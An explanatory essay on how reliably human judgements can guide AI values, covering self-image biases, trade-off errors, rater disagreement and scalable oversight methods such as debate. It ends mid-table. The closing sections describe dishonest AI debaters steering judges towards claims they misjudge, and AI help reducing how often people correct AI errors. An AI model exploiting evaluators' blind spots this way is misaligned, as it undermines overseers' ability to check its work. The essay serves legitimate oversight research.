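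A stable verdict isn't always enough to guide an AI. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold a moral view even when it doesn't change the view itself. An approval-directed agent weighs risks by how much better one option is than another, so a change in strength could reverse its choice even if nobody's view had changed.

### Where the values came from

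A value can pass every test of wording and still be suspect because of its origin. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they were once given a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person has lost their reason for holding it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Selection shaped many human values, and it favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true. If so, the fact that people hold these values is no evidence that they are correct.

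Some versions of the argument target all moral values at once. They are hard to act on because any judgement about what should replace those values is open to the same doubt. Dale and Saad consider these global versions arguably the least plausible. Narrower versions target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species. In one of their hypothetical cases, people are biased against digital minds because their ancestors could cooperate only with certain kinds of creature. That bias would not be evidence about whether digital minds matter. It can't have harmed any emulated people yet, because none exist, but in a large emulation programme it could determine whether billions of copies are given any moral weight.

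Dale and Saad describe these evolutionary arguments as extremely controversial. Critics say the reasoning proves too much, because it would undermine other beliefs as well. It also has less force if moral truth depends on human attitudes, since there is then no independent truth that evolved beliefs could fail to match. Dale and Saad reply that this only partly protects moral beliefs. Someone may believe that wasting food is always wrong, but give up that belief after learning and reflecting on why humans came to hold it. If moral truth is what people would accept after reflection, the evolutionary history can still count against her present view.

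The argument is therefore a reason to be less confident in some values, but it doesn't show which ones to drop. For powerful AI systems, Dale and Saad think it is safer to change values too little in response to such arguments than too much. People can make a missed improvement later, but a mistaken change could be catastrophic.

### What reasoning can add

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks Dai's comparison between people and machine-learning systems is weaker than it looks. He agrees that quick, intuitive value judgements would go badly wrong outside present environments. But people can also reason explicitly and notice the limits of their own knowledge, which should help them recognise cases their intuitions can't handle. Explicit reasoning has already worked well in environments far from the one in which humans evolved. For example, people have developed workable rules for organ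 transplants and international law. Reasoning has also extended physics to atoms and galaxies, so it might be able to extend ethics to emulated minds.

The experiments on philosophers do little to refute this. The philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect typically spent a minute or two on each case, not months arguing with people who disagreed. Dai accepts that explicit reasoning may reach correct judgements given enough time and friendly discussion, but he doubts that it does so quickly or for more than a small fraction of people. He also thinks that a persuasive but wrong argument is an adversarial example for reasoning. Shah, on balance, agreed that such arguments probably exist. People also worked out the rules for transplants through decades of trial and revision, which a single irreversible decision doesn't allow.

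Christiano says hardly anyone denies that some inputs make people judge badly, and he agrees that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. He disagrees with Dai about how urgent the problem is compared with building an AI that tries to do what its operators want. Shah similarly suggests that researchers can leave this problem until later if safety work can advance in step with AI capabilities. Christiano also expects people to need different remedies from machine-learning systems. Developers can retrain a classifier on the inputs that fooled it, but nobody can retrain an electorate that way, so the remedies for people may be policies and technologies that protect deliberation from outside pressure.

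The answer depends on how much time a well-meaning AI would leave people to think. If it helps them slow down and deliberate before making irreversible choices, then solving Christiano's problem first makes Dai's easier. If it delivers new technologies faster than anyone can decide what to do with them, as Dai fears, people may make the important choices before they get help deliberating.

People may also have a safeguard in that their intuition and reasoning can check each other. In the population example, the larger world has more total welfare but seems intuitively wrong. Someone who notices this conflict can stop before acting on either judgement, whereas a simple classifier gives no such warning. Dai accepts that this check often protects people from manipulation by others. He thinks it can fail, though, when wishful thinking biases intuition and reasoning in the same direction, or when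 someone is so confident in one that they ignore the other. He counts cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism among the cases in which other humans got past the check, and he doubts that it would hold against a much more powerful search for persuasive arguments. Even someone who notices the conflict between the two worlds still has to work out whether to trust intuition or theory.

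## Do people judge distant choices by their values or by how they wish to see themselves?

When people's values give no firm answer, their responses may depend on what they would like to believe about themselves. A self-image effect is a shift in a person's answer towards what makes them look good to themselves or others. For example, someone asked whether emulated people should have full legal rights in 2070 may enjoy being the kind of person who says yes, and her answer has no consequences for her today. If an AI acts on answers like hers, people may have to live with plans they approved mainly because approving felt good.

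### How self-signalling works

In *Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model people as unsure of their own values and inferring them from their past choices. A woman who gives to charity may later remember the gift better than her mixed feelings about it, and conclude that she is generous. She values that belief, so she has a reason to give beyond the good the gift does. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a survey of the research, calls this self-signalling because the action is a signal to her future self.

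An answer is then worth its consequences plus what it tells the person about herself. Suppose an option costs a woman 10 if someone carries it out, and saying yes gives her 2 in self-image whatever happens next. If p is the chance that someone carries it out, saying yes is worth

2 − 10p.

If there is a 10 per cent chance that her answer will be acted on, the expected cost of saying yes is 1 and she still gains 1 overall, so she says yes. If it is certain to be acted on, saying yes would leave her 8 worse off, so she says no. Her answer changes at 20 per cent. An AI that acts on answers people gave as if the question were hypothetical raises the chance to 100 per cent after they have answered, so she will have approved a plan that leaves her 8 worse off.

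Asking more people makes this bias worse. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a plan that would leave each of them 10 worse off, but each gets a self-image benefit worth 2 from voting yes. If the other 1,000 vote at random, each person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote, so the expected loss from voting yes is only 0.25. If she expects the others to vote yes, her chance of deciding is even smaller. Everybody therefore votes yes, and each person ends up 8 worse off. Averaging the votes doesn't remove the bias, because it pushes everyone in the same direction.

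The fixed value of 2 is a simplification. A generous answer that requires almost no sacrifice is poor evidence of generosity, and a person who fully understood her own motives would gain little from giving one. But people seem to understand their own motives only partly. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which participants could let an agent divide money for them. Participants looked for agents with a record of favouring the person who hired them, and afterwards felt less responsible for the selfish result.

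Self-image can also outweigh real consequences. In another study in the survey, 40 per cent of a sample of German students refused to click anonymously on a sentence supporting the destruction of the environment, even though they understood that the only effect would be a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. The theory also predicts that people will treat some thoughts as taboo. A person may refuse to consider what a life is worth because calmly putting a price on it would suggest to her that she is cold. Yet anyone deciding between imperfect emulation now and better emulation in twenty years has to weigh deaths against damaged memories.

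### Imagined and real choices

People generally say they would pay far more for something than they pay when the money is real. Self-signalling predicts that this gap is largest for things that reflect well on the buyer. Bénabou and Henkel report that Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter tested this prediction. People offered significantly more to protect endangered animals when the offer was hypothetical than when it was real, but their hypothetical and real offers for a restaurant voucher did not differ significantly.

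The gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do can be very large when a choice involves harm. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. They could spend up to £1 per shock to weaken it, with the full £1 preventing it altogether. Whatever they kept could be multiplied up to ten times. They had met the volunteer, felt a mild shock themselves, and watched what they believed was live video of the volunteer's hand. The volunteer was actually an accomplice, and the videos were recordings. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do.

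People who imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who faced it kept £12.52. Only 7 per cent of the first group said they would keep anything, but everyone in the second group kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent had predicted the opposite, that people would inflict less harm when the choice was real.

Self-image does not seem to explain the whole gap between imagined and real choices. In a second experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the imaginary version more and more detailed, and people said they would keep more money at each step. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the volunteer, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. Their answers did not differ significantly from the real choices. They could still give a noble answer without losing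 money, so if self-image had caused the whole gap, the gap should have remained. The short description may have given people too little to imagine, so that they fell back on the rule that hurting others for money is wrong. However, the group was small, and missing detail does not explain the voucher result as easily, unless restaurant meals are so familiar that people need no detail.

Real choices aren't always more selfish than hypothetical ones. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) showed 192 students a cage of five mice and a cage with one mouse, both wired to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these students, 16 per cent let the five take the shock, compared with 34 per cent of the 83 students who only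 imagined the choice. The students had nothing to gain either way, so it is unclear why self-image would matter. Bostyn and colleagues suggest people may misjudge a situation they have never been in, or that refusing to harm the single mouse looks more virtuous, but they call both speculation. Bénabou and Henkel report that another study found no gap between real and hypothetical answers in a trolley dilemma.

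All the students had also answered ten written dilemmas beforehand. Their answers predicted their choices if they only imagined the mice, but not significantly if they faced real ones. Bialek (2019) disputes the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. That conclusion is uncertain because the estimated link with real choices, though weaker, was so imprecise that it could have been as strong as the link with imagined choices. The students were also, on average, 55 per cent sure that no shocks would follow.

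### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their self-image by avoiding facts. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking $6 left a stranger with $1, while taking $5 gave the stranger $5 too. Of the 19 people who knew this, 74 per cent took the $5.

A further 32 people knew only that there was an even chance of this conflict, in which taking $6 instead of $5 left a stranger $4 worse off. Otherwise the stranger's payments were swapped, and taking $6 was better for both. They could click a button to find out which case they were in, for free. Only 56 per cent did so, and 87 per cent of the rest took the $6. Somebody who would give up $1 to get a stranger $4 more has good reason to click, but not clicking lets a person take the $6 without knowingly hurting anyone.

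The original experiment was small, but across 22 studies with 6,531 participants, 40 per cent avoided the information. Self-image seems to account for only part of this. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler ran a version in which the dollar at stake went to a third person, so people could not be choosing selfishly. Many still avoided the information, and Exley and Kessler attribute between 19 and 34 per cent of the avoidance to self-image. The rest may come from inattention or confusion.

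An evaluator can likewise avoid learning about a long plan's harms by skipping the section that describes them, so how the plan is presented may matter a good deal. In a study by Zachary Grossman, avoidance almost disappeared when people had to actively choose not to learn the consequences. A system that displays the harms unless the evaluator asks it not to would probably get better-informed approvals than one that puts them behind a link.

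### Near and far thinking

Distance in time might change judgement even when people know that a choice is binding. In 2008 Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman reported four experiments on choices about donations, public policy and self-improvement, in which what people wanted to do conflicted with what they thought they should do. People chose the "should" option more often when the choice would take effect far in the future. For example, someone might support a fuel tax that starts in four years but oppose the same tax next month. The arithmetic of self-signalling can cover this case too. If a cost that arrives in several years feels a tenth as large as it would now, it affects the answer as much as a 10 per cent chance of paying the full cost.

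Rogers and Bazerman partly explained their result with construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that happen to others, or that are unlikely. For example, someone might think of a wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but think about what to wear and how to get there the day before. On this account, people judge distant choices by principles and near ones by practical details.

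The economist Robin Hanson built a broader and more cynical view on this research. He calls the two styles near and far modes. In near mode, people attend to details and make practical decisions because they will bear the consequences of their mistakes. In far mode, they think in ideals and simple theories, and Hanson argues that much of this thinking serves to make a good impression. If he is right, people answer questions about 2070 in far mode, where results do the least to correct their thinking.

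The psychological theory has done badly in large replications. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. Locking a door, for example, could be described as turning a key or as securing the house. The effect of distance in time was 0.92 standard deviations in the original study and 0.08 in the replication. An effect of 0.08 means that a random person thinking about the distant future would give more abstract answers than a random person thinking about tomorrow about 52 per cent of the time, rather than the 74 per cent implied by the original study.

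The effect of distance in space fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and making events less likely had an effect of 0.03. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this disappeared once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for the abstract descriptions sounding more pleasant. They calculate that a study would need nearly 5,000 people to detect the effect of time reliably, while the typical earlier study had 70.

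Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They criticise the failed replication for inattentive participants, poor translations and weak manipulations of distance, and they report a new replication that does find an effect of time. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was still only 0.08 after Calderon and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check. A team reporting at SIPS (2025), a conference on improving psychological research, also repeated 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

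These results leave very little support for the idea that distant judgements differ because people think more abstractly about distant things. They do not show that distant and near judgements are the same, because Calderon and colleagues measured how people describe actions, not what moral choices they make. Rogers and Bazerman's finding could be real even if their explanation is wrong. Hanson's suspicion could also be right without any difference in abstraction, as long as people are free to pose when their answers have no consequences for them. But the broad claim that the mind has a separate mode for distant things now needs better evidence.

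### Are distant judgements worse or better?

The case against distant judgement is that the person making it doesn't pay for it. An evaluator who approves a plan that demands great sacrifices in 2070 gets the satisfaction now, while people who never answered the question make the sacrifices. Some generous choices also seem to be ones that people would rather escape. In an experiment by Dana and colleagues in 2006, people first decided how to share $10 with a stranger. They could then take $9 instead, and the stranger would never learn that there had been anything to share. About 28 per cent took it. Keeping the whole $10 would have paid more, so these people were giving up a dollar to avoid either sharing or openly refusing to share. (The exit also spared them the stranger's opinion, so this isn't purely a matter of self-image.)

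On the other hand, having something to gain is usually a reason to distrust a judge. Courts remove judges from cases in which they have a stake. Many of the people who kept £12.52 in the shock experiment would probably agree, on reflection, that they should have paid more. It therefore seems wrong to treat their choice as evidence of what they truly value and the choices of those who imagined paying as mere vanity. Distance may let people decide without temptation, as when someone commits today to saving part of next year's salary.

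Self-image also affects near judgement. When people have something to gain, they look for excuses that let them take it and still think well of themselves. Bénabou and Henkel report that people make more mistakes in simple addition when the mistakes benefit them at a charity's expense. In other experiments, people became more averse to risk when the risk gave them a reason not to donate, and judged fairness differently when their own share was at stake than when they were dividing money between two strangers. We therefore can't treat a person's real choices as a clean measure of her values and use them to correct her hypothetical choices.

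Distance may improve one part of a judgement and damage another. A person with no stake may see more clearly that it is wrong to hurt a stranger for money, but she has little reason to work out how much anyone should give up to prevent it. In the payment studies, people who overstate what they would pay for endangered animals may still care about the animals. But an AI that has to trade one good against another needs an accurate amount, so even a sincere and admirable answer could lead it to a seriously wrong decision.

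### How to tell the difference

Grossman tested this in 2015 by having people make decisions about sharing money that were either certain to take effect or had a one in three chance of doing so. People were slightly more generous when the chance was one in three, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the example above, a person who gains 2 in self-image says yes only if the cost is below 2 when the choice is certain to take effect, but below 6 when the chance is one in three. Everyone with a cost between 2 and 6 should therefore have switched from no to yes. Either few people were in that range or self-image mattered less than the model assumes. A chance of one in three may also be too high to feel hypothetical.

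Even a clear result would not show whether the distant answer is better. When people are less likely to have to pay, they risk less by posing as generous, but they are also less tempted to be selfish, and both changes push them towards the generous option. To find out which answer people stand by, researchers could show someone both her distant answer and her near one, after she has lived with the consequences, and ask which should have counted. They could also let her pay to cancel her earlier choice when it is due. Her first answer was probably a pose if she pays to cancel it and is still glad afterwards, but it was closer to what she values if she is glad to have been held to it.

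Regret can be hard to interpret, though. According to *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (Medical Xpress, 2018), Bostyn noticed that students who had pressed the button in the mouse experiment often seemed apologetic. They may have thought they had done wrong, or wanted the experimenter to think well of them.

None of these experiments asked people to evaluate an AI's plans, so the results may not carry over. A paid annotator who rates hundreds of answers a day may feel that the ratings reveal nothing about her. She may also feel less responsible because the machine made the plan, as people did when they let an agent divide the money. Someone with the final say over a famous decision might care a great deal about how it reflects on her. The effect also depends on how likely evaluators think the AI is to act on what they say. This problem is clearest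 with an approval-directed agent, because most of the ratings it acts on are hypothetical.

Developers could partly measure how self-image affects ratings by showing two groups the same plans and truthfully telling only one group that the system will carry out the highest-rated plan. If the groups' ratings differ, developers should not treat the ratings from the uninformed group as permission to act. This test works for plans whose burdens reach the evaluators within months. For a plan set in 2070, knowing that it will be carried out may change the ratings very little, since the evaluators still won't bear the burdens.

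An evaluator may also never find out whether she was right. In experiments where people received hints about how well they had done on an intelligence test, they gave more weight to good news than to bad. Bénabou and Henkel report that this bias was stronger when participants did not expect to learn their true rank. If the same holds for plans, an evaluator will find it easiest to keep believing she chose wisely and generously when the results arrive after her death.

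## Can people compare options that differ in many ways at once?

An evaluator who answers sincerely still has to weigh each option's advantages against its disadvantages. Starting the brain-emulation programme now would be better than waiting in some ways and worse in others, and she has to judge which option is better overall. People often add up advantages and disadvantages incorrectly, even when each one has a monetary value.

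### How trade-offs cause mistakes

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure of how easy two options are to compare. Each option has several attributes, and each attribute k has a weight β_k for how much it matters. For options x and y, the measure is

ratio = |Σ β_k(x_k − y_k)| / Σ |β_k(x_k − y_k)|.

One measure of how easy two options are to compare divides the difference in their total value by the sum of their differences on every attribute, whichever option each difference favours. If one option leads by 3 on a single attribute and ties on the rest, the ratio is 3/3 = 1, the highest possible, because there is nothing to trade off. If it leads by 10 on one attribute and trails by 7 on another, its overall lead is still 3, but the ratio is 3/17, or about 0.18. Higher stakes don't make the comparison easier by this measure, since a lead of 10,000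 and a deficit of 7,000 also give about 0.18.

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure by asking people to pick the cheaper of two phone plans for a customer whose data use they knew. The plans had two to four kinds of charge, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte, so every problem had a right answer. Across 662 problems, the straight line that best fitted the results was

error rate = 0.32 − 0.26 × ratio.

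This gives an error rate of about 6 per cent at a ratio of 1 and 27 per cent at 0.18, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The relationship stayed the same after adjusting for how much money the better plan saved. The ratio explained about a third of the variation in error rates between problems, so other factors also matter a good deal.

People also contradicted themselves more often on the harder problems. When they saw the same problem twice, they switched plans about 5 per cent of the time if there was almost nothing to trade off, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. They still switched less often than they would have if their errors were random. Someone who errs at random 27 per cent of the time should switch on 39 per cent of repeats (2 × 0.27 × 0.73), but the fitted figure at a ratio of 0.18 is about 23 per cent. Some people may have made the same mistake twice,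 or a minority may have guessed while the rest calculated.

The phone plans were easier in one important way, because the customer's data use converted every charge into dollars and so gave participants the weights. Nobody has told the emulation evaluator how many years of life are worth a year of memories, so she has to find the weights as well as do the sum.

An adviser can make the comparison easier by combining some of the attributes for the person judging. Suppose one option leads by 7 on the first attribute, trails by 8 on the second and leads by 4 on the third. Its net lead is 3 and the differences total 19, a ratio of 0.16. If the adviser merges the first two attributes into a single deficit of 1, the differences total 5 and the ratio rises to 0.6. But the adviser then decides how much of one attribute makes up for the other, which is a reason for care when the adviser is an AI.

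### Choosing and rating can give opposite answers

In Shubatt and Yang's model, people who choose between two options make mistakes but pick the better one more often than not, so a majority vote among many people would usually pick it too. Adding a third option can introduce a bias. Suppose two plans are hard to compare, and someone adds a third that is clearly worse than the first but hard to compare with the second. People now know that the first plan is better than the third, and they lean towards it. Marketing researchers call the added option a decoy. In 2014 Shane Frederick and colleagues found that decoys often stopped working when people saw or tasted the options instead of reading numbers about them, but anyone comparing plans for 2070 will have to rely on descriptions and numbers.

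The order of the options may matter too. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) suggests giving each policymaker the options in a different random order, because people remember the first and last items best.

The form of the question can even reverse people's ranking. In another of Shubatt and Yang's experiments, 151 people considered near-certain small prizes, such as a 98 per cent chance of $4.50, and long shots, such as a 19 per cent chance of $23.50, which pays about the same on average. People mostly took the near-certain prizes when choosing directly, but put higher values on the long shots when asked what sum of money each was worth. When asked what chance of winning $24 would be just as good as each option, they ranked the near-certain prizes higher again.

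Shubatt and Yang argue that people struggle to compare a long shot with a certain sum, so their valuations drift towards the middle of the sums on offer, which is too high for a long shot. RLHF mostly collects choices between answers, while an approval-directed agent needs ratings of single actions. The same evaluator might therefore choose one complicated plan over another for RLHF, but rate the other plan higher for an approval-directed agent.

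### The pull towards the middle

Economists have measured this drift by asking people how far they trust their own decisions. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether her decision is the best by her own standards, given what she knows. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) report experiments in which more than 3,000 people valued lotteries, judged probabilities from evidence and forecast the stock market. After a participant valued a lottery, for example, the researchers asked how certain she was that its true value to her lay within 50 cents of her answer. People expressed some doubt about more than 80 per cent of these valuations.

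The more doubt people expressed, the less their answers changed when the probabilities did. Enke and Graeber describe the average answer as

λ × (best answer) + (1 − λ) × (default answer),

where the default is what a person would say without thinking, usually something in the middle, and λ falls as her thinking becomes noisier. When they made the problems harder, for instance by writing the probabilities as algebra, people became less sure and their answers moved closer to the middle. They leave open whether doubt itself causes the drift or only accompanies it.

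In their column *Cognitive uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber describe how intelligence officers told Barack Obama in 2011 that the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan was between 30 and 95 per cent. Obama called it 50:50, which Enke and Graeber interpret as meaning "I don't know".

If ratings of plans behave in the same way, the pull does most damage when an evaluator is surer about some outcomes than others. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of a familiar outcome that deserves a rating of 1, and a 10 per cent chance of an unfamiliar one that deserves 0. The plan deserves 0.90, so an agent should prefer a safe alternative rated 0.92. But if the evaluator is unsure about the unfamiliar outcome, with λ = 0.5 and a default of 0.5, she rates it 0.25. The plan's expected rating rises to 0.925, and the agent chooses it over the safe alternative. If she had been equally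 unsure about every outcome, the pull would have moved all her ratings towards the default by the same proportion, and the order of the plans would not have changed.

Developers could ask evaluators how sure they are of their ratings and treat the less certain ones with more caution. Doubt also makes people easier to influence. In an earlier working paper on choices over time, Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

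### Long delays

People asked what a future payment is worth today typically discount it steeply for the first few months and much less for each further year. Economists usually attribute this to a special attachment to having money now. To test that explanation, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked people to value an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time. This requires the same arithmetic as valuing $50 in 12 months, but involves no waiting. The right answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or about $31.

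People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. A $50 payment that shrinks for 84 rounds, the equivalent of seven years, is worth $1.62. Apparent impatience fell as the number of rounds grew, and this fall was 86 per cent as strong as the one seen with longer delays. People's errors in the task without delays were correlated with their answers in the task with delays (0.34). The delayed payments in this comparison were hypothetical. In a separate experiment with real food-delivery vouchers and delays of up to a year, apparent impatience again fell more strongly among people who doubted their answers.

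An AI that used such answers to infer how much people care about later years would partly be learning their arithmetic mistakes. The longest delay in the study was seven years, so we can only guess how people would treat the difference between 30 and 60 years, but nothing in these results suggests they would handle it better.

### Insensitivity to scale

People also have trouble taking large numbers into account. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and answer according to how they feel about that image,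 which is the same for any number of birds.

An AI that treated these payments as the cost of losing the birds would make terrible choices. It would prefer a 50% chance of losing 200,000 birds, at an expected cost of $44 (half of $88), to the certain loss of 2,000, at a cost of $80, even though the gamble kills 50 times as many birds on average.

Researchers later disputed how typical this result is. Exxon funded the study while facing claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and respondents' low sensitivity to the number of birds made such surveys look useless for setting damages. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent" of the population, so people may reasonably have seen all three losses as small. In 1997 Richard Carson listed more than 30 studies in which people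 offered significantly more for a larger benefit. Desvousges and colleagues replied in 2012 that a difference can be statistically significant but still far too small.

It is hard to say how much more people should offer to save more birds, because nobody knows what a bird should be worth to a given person. Someone with $80 to spare for wildlife might sensibly offer it in all three cases. Insensitivity is easier to call a mistake when a problem has a right answer. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 experiments, and in every one that had a right answer, people responded less to changes in the facts than they should have. In 93 per cent of the 30 experiments, people who were less sure of their decisions responded more weakly. Full insensitivity to scale may therefore be rare, but partial insensitivity seems common, and it would matter a great deal to an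 evaluator comparing harm to a million people with harm to a billion.

### Too difficult, or incomparable?

A comparison may also be hard because neither option is better. In 2002 the philosopher Ruth Chang gave the example of someone to whom a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea. If the two were equal, any improvement to the tea would make it better than the coffee. Yet she may prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the first tea and still not find it better than the coffee. The coffee is then neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the first tea. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Many who accept it conclude that the options are incomparable, while Chang thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

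One reply is that the drinker doesn't know which is better. Suppose the coffee is worth 50 to her, and the tea is worth either 40 or 60 but she can't tell which. A small improvement makes the tea worth 41 or 61, and she is as unsure as before. She is right to withhold judgement, even though one drink is better. Chang answers that a person can hardly be ignorant of how two drinks taste to her when she has just tried them. This is a fair answer for coffee and tea, but a much weaker one for life as an emulation, which nobody has tried.

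People's choices alone may not settle the matter, because Shubatt and Yang's measure predicts much the same pattern in someone who attaches an exact value to everything. Suppose the coffee leads by 10 on one attribute and the tea by 10 on another, and the improvement adds 1 to the tea's lead. Comparing the improved tea with the original is easy, because the ratio is 1. Comparing it with the coffee gives a net lead of 1 out of total differences of 21, a ratio of about 0.05, so this person will often fail to see that the tea is now better.

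What an AI should do next depends on whether two plans are hard to compare or on a par. More time or better information can help with a difficult comparison, but no amount of study will find a winner between plans that are on a par, though a reward model will still produce one. Suppose evaluators split evenly between the coffee and the original tea, and 94 per cent prefer the improved tea to the original. The RLHF formula then implies that 94 per cent will also prefer the improved tea to the coffee. If only 55 per cent do, no set of scores can fit all three results. Developers who saw this would know that the scores were misleading, but not whether the cause was difficulty or incomparability.

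### What agreement between raters shows

People who rate AI outputs disagree fairly often. In 2022 OpenAI reported that the labellers who trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. For its GDPval test in 2025, OpenAI asked experienced professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations without telling them which were made by AI, and they agreed about 71 per cent of the time. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but professional experience didn't remove the disagreement.

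Disagreement limits how accurate raters can be. If a comparison has one right answer and two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Raters who disagree on 29 per cent of comparisons must therefore be wrong at least 14.5 per cent of the time on average. Agreement gives no matching guarantee, since raters who share a mistake agree perfectly. Only with further assumptions does it say how accurate they are. If each rater is right with probability q and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

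q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 71 per cent then means that q is about 0.82 or about 0.18, because raters who are wrong 82 per cent of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 82 per cent of the time.

How often two people agree also depends on which options they compare. If they made errors independently at the rates in the phone experiment, they would agree about 89 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1 and 61 per cent at a ratio of 0.18. A developer could raise the agreement rate by dropping the hard pairs, without any improvement in people's judgement. The model would then learn least about the trade-offs involved in long-run decisions.

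Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, since they may weigh the same attributes differently or face options that are on a par. Asking each rater the same question again helps to show why they disagree. If people repeat their own earlier answers but differ from one another, random error is not the main cause, and they may have different values or make different consistent mistakes. Shubatt and Yang could tell mistakes from differences in values because one phone plan was cheaper, but nobody has a known correct answer to check against for the emulation programme.

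## Does help from AI make people reliable judges?

An evaluator who finds a plan too complicated to judge alone could ask an AI for help. Researchers call this amplified oversight or scalable oversight. If it works, human judgement could remain the standard for evaluating even systems that know far more than the people who check them.

### How the help should work

The simplest form of AI help is a critique. One AI produces an answer, another lists possible flaws, and a person checks each objection before deciding. Confirming a flaw is often far easier than finding it. A programmer might miss a bug in 2,000 lines of code but confirm it within a minute once a critic gives her an input that makes the program fail. She still has to check, because critics also report flaws that don't exist, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

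Another approach is for an AI to split a question into smaller ones, and to keep splitting those until a person can answer each. The AI then combines the person's answers to answer the original question. Iterated amplification, which Christiano helped to develop, repeats this in rounds. In each round, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI, and developers train a new AI to give those answers directly. The new AI then helps the person with harder questions in the next round.

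Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, requires even less of the person. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one won. Suppose one AI offers an argument with ten premises, each resting on ten further claims, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, too many for the judge to read. But if the conclusion is false and the reasoning is valid, at least one of the ten premises is false. The opponent points to that premise, then to a false claim beneath it, and after six choices the judge has a single small claim to check.

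All these methods assume that the person judges the final small question correctly. When a task has many parts, small chances of error compound. In a debate, she makes only one judgement, so random errors don't build up. But a debater defending a false answer can steer the debate towards a claim she is likely to misjudge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

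### People correct fewer errors when an AI helps

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested AI help on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They chose questions that have reliable answers but that people and AI both often get wrong. Many resemble real oversight work, such as judging whether a chatbot's last message is deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. The 416 raters were paid online workers, and the most common answer among three of them counted as the human answer.

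Without help, these committees were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 per cent. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, while the reverse happened on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0 per cent (65.3 + 12.7). Pairing Sonnet with a second AI, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, would have been less useful than pairing it with the committees, because the two AIs' errors overlapped more.

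Some raters then saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7 per cent with the three answers and 64.5 per cent with the subtasks. But people corrected the AI's errors much less often. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with the three answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 per cent to 21.8 per cent with the subtasks.

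Total accuracy can rise while this happens, because

accuracy = P(AI wrong) × q₀ + P(AI right) × q₁,

where q₀ is how often people are right when the AI is wrong, and q₁ is how often they are right when the AI is right. Help that pulls people towards the AI's answer lowers q₀ and raises q₁. The AI is right more often than it is wrong, so the total can go up. The published figures for Gemini imply roughly the following numbers of correct human answers per 100 items:

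| | People alone | People with subtask help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini wrong (36.6 items) | 13.2 | 8.0 |
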